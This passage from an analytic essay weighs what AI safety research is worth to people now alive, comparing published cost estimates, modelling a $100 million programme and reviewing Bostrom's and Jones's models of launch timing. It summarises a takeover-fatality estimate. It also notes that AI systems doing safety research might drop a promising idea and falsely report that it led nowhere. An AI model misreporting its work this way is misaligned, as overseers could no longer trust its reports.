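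### Estimates from 2026

Several new estimates have appeared since AI became more capable, and they differ even more than Lewis's and Lifland's. Most include people who don't exist yet, so they need adjusting to count only people alive today.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) includes a deliberately low estimate that counts only people alive now. It assumes that 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and together have a 1% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It also assumes that extinction would come in 30 years, when the average person now alive would otherwise have ten years left to live. Each year of a researcher's work then saves about 40 years of life, which the post treats as one whole life.

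The post compares this with donating £3,000 a year, which would save about 1.2 lives, and calls the research slightly worse. That comparison may help a researcher choosing a career, but a donor also has to pay the researcher. If that costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, the research costs about $3,600 per life-year, more than 40 times the charities' cost per life-year.

In the post's middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of reducing the risk by five percentage points. Excluding people not yet born lowers the benefits by less than a fifth. Each researcher then saves about 830,000 life-years a year, at 18 cents per life-year. The two cases differ by a factor of 20,000, mostly because of different guesses about how much the research achieves.

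*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year university student, estimates that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. The calculation counts about 90 billion people, of whom about 9% are alive now. If only they are counted, the research is worth about $460,000 a year in donations. If each researcher still costs $150,000, saving a living person costs roughly $1,700, about a third of what the charities spend to save a life.

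The student used a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe, wrongly attributing it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In May 2026 a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was actually 25%, which would make the research about 33 times more valuable. The student now defends the original calculation only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply. But under more pessimistic guesses about the research, its value to living people falls to about $90,000 a year in donations, less than the researcher costs. The main estimate assumes that each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk, a number from a forum comment.

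A reader objected that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. A 10% chance that the research does harm, as large as the good it would otherwise do, would lower the expected benefit by only a fifth. But this reader believes that much past safety research was harmful. If that is right, the choice of which research to fund matters more to a donor than the field's average cost per life.

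*Introducing Impact List* (2026) describes a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. Its default estimate for AI risk is about $137 per life, and the version posted on LessWrong ranks AI risk as the most cost-effective of the site's 28 causes. The site counts benefits over the next 100 years and treats 80 years of healthy life as one life. Perhaps a third of the life-years gained would go to people alive now, so counting only their benefits gives about $5 per life-year, or around $170 per person. AI models produced most of the site's estimates, largely by combining earlier work from effective altruists, so the site's low figure is not independent support for theirs.

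Adjusted to count only living people, the main estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| GiveWell's charities | $83 |
| Lewis, using single numbers | $4,000 |
| Lifland | $12 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case | $3,600 |
| The same, middle case | $0.18 |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, original inputs | about $54 |
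| *Introducing Impact List* | about $5 |

If the student's $54 estimate is too optimistic by a factor of more than about 1.5, the research would be less cost-effective than the charities. For the $5 estimate in *Introducing Impact List*, that factor is about 17. Errors of that size are quite possible because nobody has measured how much research reduces the risk. A comment on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites a similarly wide range from an older model, $16 to $12,000 per life saved in the present generation.

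Better evidence will be hard to get. Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* says randomised trials are impossible. Donors also lack a public evaluator like GiveWell. A comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests that few people have the skill to do such evaluations, and that publishing criticism is uncomfortable in a small field. Large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, since they can share them privately with their donors.

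The field's average may not matter much to someone choosing a single grant. Lifland noted that some AI projects, such as funding ARC, seemed much more effective than the last dollar spent on AI risk.

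## Estimating what one long-shot research programme is worth

A donor estimating the value of a single grant could start with a figure from the studies of whole fields. The simplest way to compare these studies is by the cost they imply for lowering the risk by one percentage point. That cost has to be less than $48 trillion to meet the American government bar, and less than $410 billion to meet the charity bar.

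| Study | What the money buys | Cost per percentage point | Government bar | Charity bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, as used by Lifland | 0.1 points for $3 billion | $30 billion | Passes | Passes |
| Shulman and Thornley | 0.1 points for $400 billion | $4 trillion | Passes | Fails |
| Lewis | 0.01 points for $100 billion | $10 trillion | Passes | Fails |
| Jones's baseline | 0.25 points for $30 trillion | $120 trillion | Fails | Fails |

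The highest price is 4,000 times the lowest, so the choice of study decides the answer. A factor of ten comes from the size of the risk, which Lifland puts at 10% and Jones at 1%. The remaining factor of 400 comes from disagreement about how much of the risk a given sum removes. Removing a hundredth of it costs $3 billion in Lifland's calculation and $1.2 trillion in Jones's. (Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe kills five billion people rather than everyone, which makes their point worth somewhat less but changes neither verdict.)

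All four prices depend on a guess about what a very large sum would achieve, and none is specific to a particular programme. Anyone assessing one programme has to build the estimate from its parts.

### The four factors

A programme that will probably fail still lowers the risk a little, by

fall in risk = risk to people now alive × chance that the programme succeeds × chance that the result is ready and used in time × chance that nobody else would have supplied it

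"Success" here means a result that would remove the whole risk if developers adopted it. Partial successes count in proportion, so a 10% chance of removing a tenth of the risk is worth the same as a 1% chance of removing all of it.

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For instance, the chance that a result is used in time covers only cases where AI is dangerous and the programme has found a solution. A programme that has overcome the first few obstacles is usually more likely to overcome the rest. A critic who ignores this can make any project look hopeless by listing enough obstacles and estimating the odds of overcoming each on its own.

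### The risk to people now alive

This factor has the most evidence, though all of it is opinion. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four wordings of the question got similar answers. The answers depend much more on who is asked. The audience at the public event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% when the organisers asked them a similar question beforehand.

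A newer set of forecasts separates the risk by how fast AI improves. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow scenario AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

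| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some well-known individuals give higher estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20%. By contrast, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while experts gave it 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a wider gap among 22 people recruited because they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential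 catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

These numbers can't go straight into the calculation, because they count different events. The calculation needs the chance that a person now alive dies, and AI systems could take power without killing everybody. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. People might die because killing them helps the AI systems win, or because a huge industrial expansion afterwards wrecks the environment. But keeping humans alive would take very little of such systems' resources, so even a slight wish to do so might be enough. The essay puts the chance that such a wish exists and is enough at about 70%. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more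 than 10% to 15%, which would mean far more deaths.

On Redwood's guess, a 10% risk of takeover means a 5% risk of death for each person alive. The panel's 5% for 2050 is harder to convert because the result depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. Each person's risk would be about 0.5% if every such catastrophe killed just over a tenth of humanity, and 5% if it killed everybody. The two cases below use 5% and 0.4%, though some informed people would choose a higher or lower number than either.

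### The chance of success

No research programme has yet produced a way of aligning a system much more capable than people, let alone tested it, so there is no track record to base an estimate on. The main evidence is what researchers say about their own work. Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals is unusually explicit, but he runs the organisation.

His overall estimate, a cut in the risk from 20% to 19.6%, is easier to compare with the calculation here. It implies that for ARC the last three factors together come to 2%, including the smaller ways the work might help. If a few years of ARC's work cost $100 million, the price would be $250 million per percentage point, 1/120 of Lifland's figure. With a gap that large, either ARC is an extraordinary bargain or the estimate of its effect is too high.

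Selection by outside reviewers is some evidence of quality. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with governments, companies and charities from several countries, received more than 800 applications in its first round. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and researchers at Stanford working on a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. The reviewers judged feasibility and the strength of each team. These judgments help them pick the better proposals but don't measure how good the best one is.

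If we guess that the fund has a 1% chance of producing a complete solution, each of its 60 projects would have a chance of about 1 in 6,000 on average. Partial results would also count, and a well-documented failure might too. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, aims either to make progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in or to find evidence of why alignment is hard (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Strong evidence that alignment is hard could persuade developers to wait, so an assessor should credit it as a partial success.

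The two cases use 1% and 0.1%, which are ten and a hundred times lower than Christiano's 10%.

### Whether the result is ready and used in time

Forecasts of when the danger will arrive differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast is that artificial general intelligence will exist by 2050. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that many experts now think AI could transform the world within the next few years. A theory that takes fifteen years to work out would be ready before 2050 but far too late if AI transforms the world in the next few years.

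A finished result also needs someone to use it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was counting on an international agreement on gatekeepers, which now looks less likely. ARIA also says that progress in AI has disproved one of its starting hypotheses, that developers might not make dangerous general-purpose AI openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect the public from a model that anyone can download and run without it, so the programme could have met its technical goals and still missed its original purpose.

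There is some reason to hope that a new method would be adopted. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support it too, so companies that would have to adopt a new method are at least paying to look for one. They have not promised to adopt a method that makes their products slower or weaker, but governments might require it after an accident. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block or limit the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If an accident does happen, governments are much more likely to require a method that already exists than one that is still being developed.

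If the research had a 40% chance of being ready and a 50% chance of then being used, the combined chance would be 20%. The more favourable case below uses that figure, and the other case uses 10%.

#### Fast progress and slow progress

The risk is highest when AI improves fast, which is also when researchers have least time, so multiplying two averages gives too high an answer. Suppose rapid and slow progress are equally likely, and take the panel's figures for 2050 as the risk. Suppose also that a programme has a 5% chance of being in time if progress is rapid and 35% if it is slow:

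| AI progress | Risk | Chance of being in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Slow | 1% | 35% | 0.35% |
| Average of the two | 3% | 20% | 0.30% |

Multiplying the averages, 3% and 20%, gives 0.6%, which is twice the correct 0.3%. A careful assessor would calculate the whole chain separately for each speed, then average the results. The worked cases below skip this, so a reader who finds the example realistic should halve the results of those cases.

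### Whether somebody else would have supplied it

ARIA cancelled research that might well have succeeded but would have made almost no difference, and the case is unusually well documented. Its Safeguarded AI programme had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. By November 2025, general-purpose models were improving so fast that then-director David Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that he would fund none of the applicants. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon "by default". A colleague asked why they didn't just stop, and they did, shortly before applications were due to close. ARIA has since moved the £18 million to the tools themselves.

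A donor also has to ask whether another funder would have paid for the programme. If so, her grant frees that funder's money for the next project on its list, and she has added only the value of that project. This matters more now that the field has more money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to its work on AI safety, AI security and bringing people into the field, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) models how much more could follow, starting from an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Even a small share of that would pay for many programmes that lack funding today, though the money might come too late to help.

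Money still doesn't reach every good project. Coefficient Giving says it is limited by staff time and will keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Public funding is also irregular. When the Alignment Project's first grants came out in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund's own page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The fund rejected more than 740 applications, including 41 it had shortlisted. A donor who can judge such proposals herself may find some that nobody else will fund, while one who copies a large funder's choices mostly saves that funder money.

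The cases below use 30% and 10% for the chance that nobody else would have supplied the result.

### A $100 million programme, worked twice

Real programmes cost from around ten million to a few hundred million dollars. The table lists four recent programmes and the smallest cut in extinction risk that would justify each, before any discounting. For the British programmes, the government column uses Britain's value per life and population, as if Britain paid for everything. It uses the American figures for the others. The charity column converts pounds at $1.30.

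| Programme | Budget | Cut needed, government bar | Cut needed, charity bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 4.1 million |
| The Alignment Project's first round | £27 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 530,000 |
| Resolution | $160 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 260,000 |

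Coefficient Giving is funding the first and last of these. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up the mathematicians' institute, which Coefficient Giving approved 12 days after the first conversation about it.

A hypothetical $100 million programme falls within this range. With the values chosen above for each factor, it comes out like this:

| Step | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
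|---|---|---|
| Risk to people now alive | 5% | 0.4% |
| Chance that the programme succeeds | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the result is ready and used in time | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that nobody else would have supplied it | 30% | 10% |
| Fall in the risk | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 25 million |
| Expected American lives saved | 10,200 | 13.6 |
| Value at $14.2 million each | $145 billion | $193 million |
| Value divided by cost | about 1,450 | 1.9 |
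| The same, discounted at 7% for ten years | about 740 | 0.98 |
| Expected lives saved worldwide | 246,000 | 328 |
| Cost per life saved worldwide | about $400 | about $305,000 |
| Cost per percentage point | $33 billion | $25 trillion |

In the favourable case, the programme has a 99% chance of failing but still exceeds the government bar by a factor of about 1,450. Its cost per life saved is also less than a tenth of that of the best charities. Neither result depends on counting future people.

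In the unfavourable case, the programme's value is only 1.9 times the government bar. Discounting at 3% lowers this to 1.4 times, and at 7% the programme just fails. A donor trying to save as many living people as possible should reject it, because malaria nets would save about 60 times as many for the same money.

Both cases fall within the range of the published studies. The favourable case implies nearly the same price per point as Lifland's calculation, and the unfavourable case falls between Lewis's figure and Jones's. The two cases differ by a factor of 750, the product of 12.5 for the risk, 10 for the chance of success, 2 for timing and 3 for whether others would do the work. Better forecasts of the risk would therefore resolve more of the disagreement than a better estimate of adoption.

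To maximise expected lives saved, a donor who can't decide between the cases should average their falls in risk, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, rather than take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The favourable case then accounts for most of the average. If she gives it a 10% chance of being right and the unfavourable one 90%, the expected fall is about 1 in 330,000, which saves lives at roughly $4,000 each. The programme meets the charity bar if she gives the favourable case at least an 8% chance.

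This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because it assumes the favourable case is not exaggerated. If that case overstates the fall in risk tenfold, she would need to be about 81% confident in the corrected version to prefer the programme to malaria nets. The government bar is much easier to meet. At a 7% discount rate, the programme would pass it with even a 1% chance that the corrected version is right.

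### Average and marginal returns

The $100 million calculation gives the programme's average return, which is its total benefit divided by its total cost. Someone deciding whether to add money needs the marginal return, which is what the extra money achieves. The two differ because researchers do the most promising work and hire the best candidates first.

If, in the unfavourable case, the second $50 million produces only a quarter of the benefit, the first half of the budget returns $2.90 for every dollar and the second half returns 97 cents. The whole programme passes the government bar, but an official should fund only the first half.

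Coefficient Giving has promised Resolution $108 million outright, and another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. If the first part would buy 90% of the benefit, each percentage point of risk removed by the second part would cost more than four times as much as one removed by the first. Waiting to see whether the organisation can use the money well costs less than committing all of it at the start.

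Returns also diminish across a whole field. If they are logarithmic, Lifland's estimate implies that AI safety stops beating the charities once the field spends about $1.3 billion a year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists other funders, including Macroscopic Ventures, which plans to donate $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which plans to donate $20 million to $40 million. Some of these commitments cover several years, such as more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, so annual spending is lower than the totals suggest. Even so, an average dollar added to the field may no longer save living people more cheaply than malaria nets do.

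Funders accept projects of very different quality, and the field's marginal return describes the weakest ones they accept, so it is a poor guide to the best programme still looking for money. A donor with a strong reason to think that a particular programme is ten times better than those can rely on that reason instead of the field's figure. But she needs an actual reason, since everyone who applies for a grant thinks the same about their own project.

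### Subtracting harm

All four factors are probabilities, so their product can never be negative. Real programmes can raise the risk, and the assessor has to subtract the chance of harm multiplied by its size:

net fall in risk = expected reduction − chance of harm × increase in risk if harm occurs

In the favourable case, a 1% chance that the programme raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cancel a third of its benefit. In the unfavourable case, a 1-in-25,000 chance of the same increase would cancel all of it. Nobody can rule out a chance that small, so under pessimistic assumptions the more important question is whether the programme does any good on balance.

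One likely way the programme could do harm is by making AI more capable sooner. ARIA plans to release its proof tools openly so that AI companies can train their models with them. Dalrymple calls this a win for both sides, because models that are better at formal proof would make the tools more useful and could write provably secure software. The same training could also help companies build more powerful general models before anyone knows how to control them. The programme could also do harm by producing a method that only seems to work, because developers who trusted it might release a system they would otherwise have held back.

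A funder can reduce these harms through the projects she chooses and the conditions she sets. Research into why an alignment method fails gives companies less to build on than a new training technique does, and she can ask for outside testing before anyone relies on a result. She should then compare the programme with others, counting the harms of each, because a programme with a lower expected benefit but little chance of harm may be the better choice.

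### Whether AI makes mathematical research cheaper

Many speculative programmes need difficult mathematics, and AI systems are now very good at it. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and they have improved a lot since. They can also do much of the programming. ARIA cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. A small group of theorists with such a model can try far more ideas than it could two years ago.

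People can also use AI systems they don't fully trust to write formal proofs, because a simple program can check each step. ARIA wants large numbers of AI agents to search for such proofs. Resolution is studying whether automated research can make theory advance fast enough to matter. Its founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment.

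The hard part is knowing what to prove. ARIA points out that once machines do the proofs, errors will concentrate in the specifications and background assumptions, which people still have to check. A theorem that an AI system never takes a forbidden action is no use if the list of forbidden actions leaves out the dangerous ones. Agent foundations faces this problem most acutely, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions.

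AI systems will probably help less with that search. In his ARIA interview, Dalrymple points out that a proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, not just the ones a tester thought of. Nobody has a comparable way to score a definition of agency, so people still have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

A further problem for safety research is that the AI systems doing it may be misaligned. ARIA treats how much AI can speed up its programme as an open question, because that depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. Proof checking removes only part of this danger, because a checker rejects false proofs but can't detect when a model drops a promising idea and reports that it led nowhere.

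Suppose proving theorems takes up 60% of a theory group's budget and AI makes it almost free. The same research then costs 40% as much, so each dollar achieves 2.5 times more, and the work may finish sooner. But other people have the same tools, so they may be more likely to find the result themselves. If the chance that nobody else would find it falls from 30% to 10%, the benefit drops by two-thirds and the programme ends up slightly worse value than before. The savings are worth most on questions that only safety researchers are studying, because companies are unlikely to answer those anyway.

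## How timing and the benefits of advanced AI change the sum

Both worked cases for the $100 million programme count all 8.2 billion people now alive, as though the catastrophe would happen immediately. It may be decades away, and by then some of those people will have died of other causes and the rest will have fewer years left to lose.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and gives the average living person 40 more years. If the number of deaths stays the same and nearly all of them are people now alive, the stakes shrink like this:

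| Years until the catastrophe would strike | Share of today's people still alive | Average years each has left | Life-years at stake, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 36 | 88% |
| 15 | 89% | 29 | 65% |
| 30 | 77% | 17 | 34% |

In thirty years, more than three-quarters of today's people would still be alive, but saving them would protect only a third as many years of life as saving everyone today. The 77% survival figure is probably a little high, because deaths will rise as the population ages. The estimate of 40 remaining years per person is probably low, because Bostrom subtracts the median age from life expectancy at birth, and people who have reached 30 will on average live to an older age than newborns. With 45 years instead, the share of years protected would be 41%.

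Preventing a catastrophe thirty years away therefore costs about 30% more per living person saved than preventing an immediate one, and three times as much per life-year. That difference can decide a close comparison. The donor who gave the favourable case a 10% chance saves lives at about $4,000 each, which is $100 per life-year if the danger is immediate and $300 if it is thirty years away, compared with $83 for the best charities. But the favourable and unfavourable cases differ by a factor of 750, so timing matters less than what the research achieves.

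### Forty years or 1,400

These figures assume that the people saved have ordinary lifespans. Bostrom, whose estimate of 10^52 future lives helped start the argument about astronomical value, now asks what would be best for people who already exist. His answer depends on what AI could do for medicine. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it kept everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

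His simplest model offers two options, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who refuses to play stays safe. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer AI would let people live. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the threshold would fall to 33%.

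### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. People could launch later, after more safety work, and Bostrom's next model weighs the falling risk against the deaths that occur in the meantime. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years she could then expect to live. Her yearly risk of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. A launch today would have a probability p₀ of killing everyone, and safety work reduces that probability at a rate r.

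Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. She also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but this matters only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have worked, so she loses 2 points as well. She should therefore wait only briefly, and the exact answer is eight months. At a 50% risk, she gains 5 points from a year's wait and loses about 1.25, so waiting several years is worthwhile.

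Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and diminishing value for extra years. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows before it:

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life-year counts the same | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch now |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
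| Life is twice as good after the launch | launch now | 6.7 years | launch now |
| Extra years matter less to those who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the best wait because it gives much less weight to the later centuries that make an early launch attractive. A better life after launch shortens the wait, since people go without that life until then. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, waiting helps so little that Bostrom's basic model favours launching immediately even when the risk is 50%. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, launching now is best in all four versions of the model.

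#### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's formula greatly overstates the current death rate. A 2.5% yearly chance of death for 8.2 billion people would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times his own figure of 170,000. The true rate is about 0.76% a year. It is low because the world's population is young, and it will rise as people alive today age, whereas his formula keeps each person's yearly risk constant.

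At a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, waiting a year still removes 2 points of risk, while the loss from waiting is only about 0.6 points. When the first row's calculation uses the actual number of deaths, the delay that gives today's population the most life-years rises from eight months to about ten years. At a 50% risk, it rises from 9.4 years to between 17 and 19. Launching at once is still best at a 5% risk, so the correction matters most to people who think the danger is large.

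It also makes the conflict between generations easier to see. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk of dying that Bostrom hopes AI will give everybody, so she would lose almost nothing in the first years of waiting. Someone very old or ill may not survive a wait of even two years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time left.

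### How much risk growth would justify

Advanced AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should go on using a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains the simplest version, in which society runs the AI for a chosen number of years and then turns it off for good. It should stop when

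value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

For Americans, a year of life is worth about 6 times yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should run it until the multiple reaches 10. With the same growth but a yearly risk above about 1.7%, society should never start.

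How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a 33% risk of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. If instead there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a life, which many economists find more realistic, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

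Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does. Take someone with a 1% yearly chance of dying who discounts the future at 1% and expects 2% growth without AI. If her well-being has a ceiling of the kind just described, even unlimited wealth would justify only a 7% risk of extinction. If AI also halved her yearly chance of dying, the justifiable risk would rise to 30%. Bostrom likewise reads Jones's results as showing that falling death rates greatly increase the risk worth taking. Jones's fuller model also gives weight to people not yet born, so it does not measure only the present generation's interests.

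Houlden added a possible pause for safety work. With 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9% reduced welfare in most of the cases he tried, but raised it by 3.27% in the best case. He later found an error in his code for the best pause length, so his original figures for that length are unreliable.

### Objections to Bostrom

#### The 1,400 years

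In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom conceded that he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. If AI adds only 20 years, his formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months in the case with a 20% risk. But people who doubt that AI will bring very long lives still have reason to hurry. If there is a 10% chance that AI brings the 1,400 years and a 90% chance that it leaves lifespans as they are, the best delay in the same case is under three years.

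The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. One commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get it. In that case, a successful launch would raise average life expectancy by about four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. Wide but slow access is more plausible, and the acceptable risk would then fall somewhere between these two cases. Other commenters worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using obedient AI to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's models don't include such outcomes, and adding them would favour more caution.

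Another commenter complained that Bostrom gives no probability for longer lives without superintelligence. He does model the effect, but as a variation on his main result. In one scenario with a 50% risk, he assumes that ordinary medicine lowers death rates to the level superintelligence would achieve, and the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. His reply gave no probability either. He said that progress on ageing has been slow and that weaker AI might speed it up, which he took as a reason to start any pause as late as possible.

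#### What people want for others

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach because it counts only people alive today and mostly considers their well-being, with little attention to what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000.

Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her children might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This leaves out many parents' wish for their children to have children and for humanity to continue. People alive today hold that wish, so someone who counts only living people can still give it weight. Bostrom agreed on LessWrong that people have such preferences, but left them for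 a separate analysis of extinction risk.

Even a modest concern for the future changes Bostrom's results. A commenter recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. At a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years. The 112 years given up in this example are nearly three times what the average person now has left, so the sacrifice would seem small only to someone confident of living the other thousand.

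#### Consent and fairness

Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a risk on their behalf. The surgery comparison is weak on this point, since a patient decides for herself and risks only her own life. Replying to a similar point on LessWrong, Bostrom said that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the people who decide may not be the ones who ought to.

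Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his simplest model gives the same result for a 97% chance of killing everybody as for the certainty of killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Most people would find the second appalling. Bostrom answered that he did not mean the model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He also thinks that actively killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even when the expected results are the same.

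Bostrom told his critics that he regards the present-people view as one of several moral views that deserve weight, not as his complete position. Häggström expects this defence and distrusts it, because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and policymakers may act on it. His worry is reasonable, but it concerns how people will use the paper and doesn't affect the arithmetic. The stronger criticisms are that the model overstates how fast people die and leaves out much of what they want, and both favour a longer wait.

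### Consequences for alignment research

If Bostrom is even partly right about medicine, successful alignment research is worth far more to each living person than estimated earlier. Someone it saves would gain 1,400 years instead of 40, which would cut the cost per life-year by a factor of 35.

The research's advantage over malaria nets grows much less. A child saved by a net today would probably live to see the new medicine too, if the catastrophe doesn't happen and the treatment reaches her country. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, she can expect about 80% of the same 1,400 years. The comparison is then roughly one life against one life, and the research's $4,000 per life again looks slightly better than the charities' $5,000. The penalty for ageing also nearly disappears, because a 70-year-old whom doctors could make young again would have as much to lose as a child.

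#### Research that brings a safe launch closer

Suppose the risk from launching advanced AI is 50% and falls by 10% a year, and a breakthrough halves it overnight. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay then falls from 9.4 years to 2.8. The risk at launch is still 19%, but the launch comes 6.6 years sooner. At today's rate, about 410 million people would die in those years, so the research saves lives by shortening the wait. In practice, competition between companies may set the launch date regardless of the risk. The breakthrough would then benefit living people by halving the risk at launch instead.

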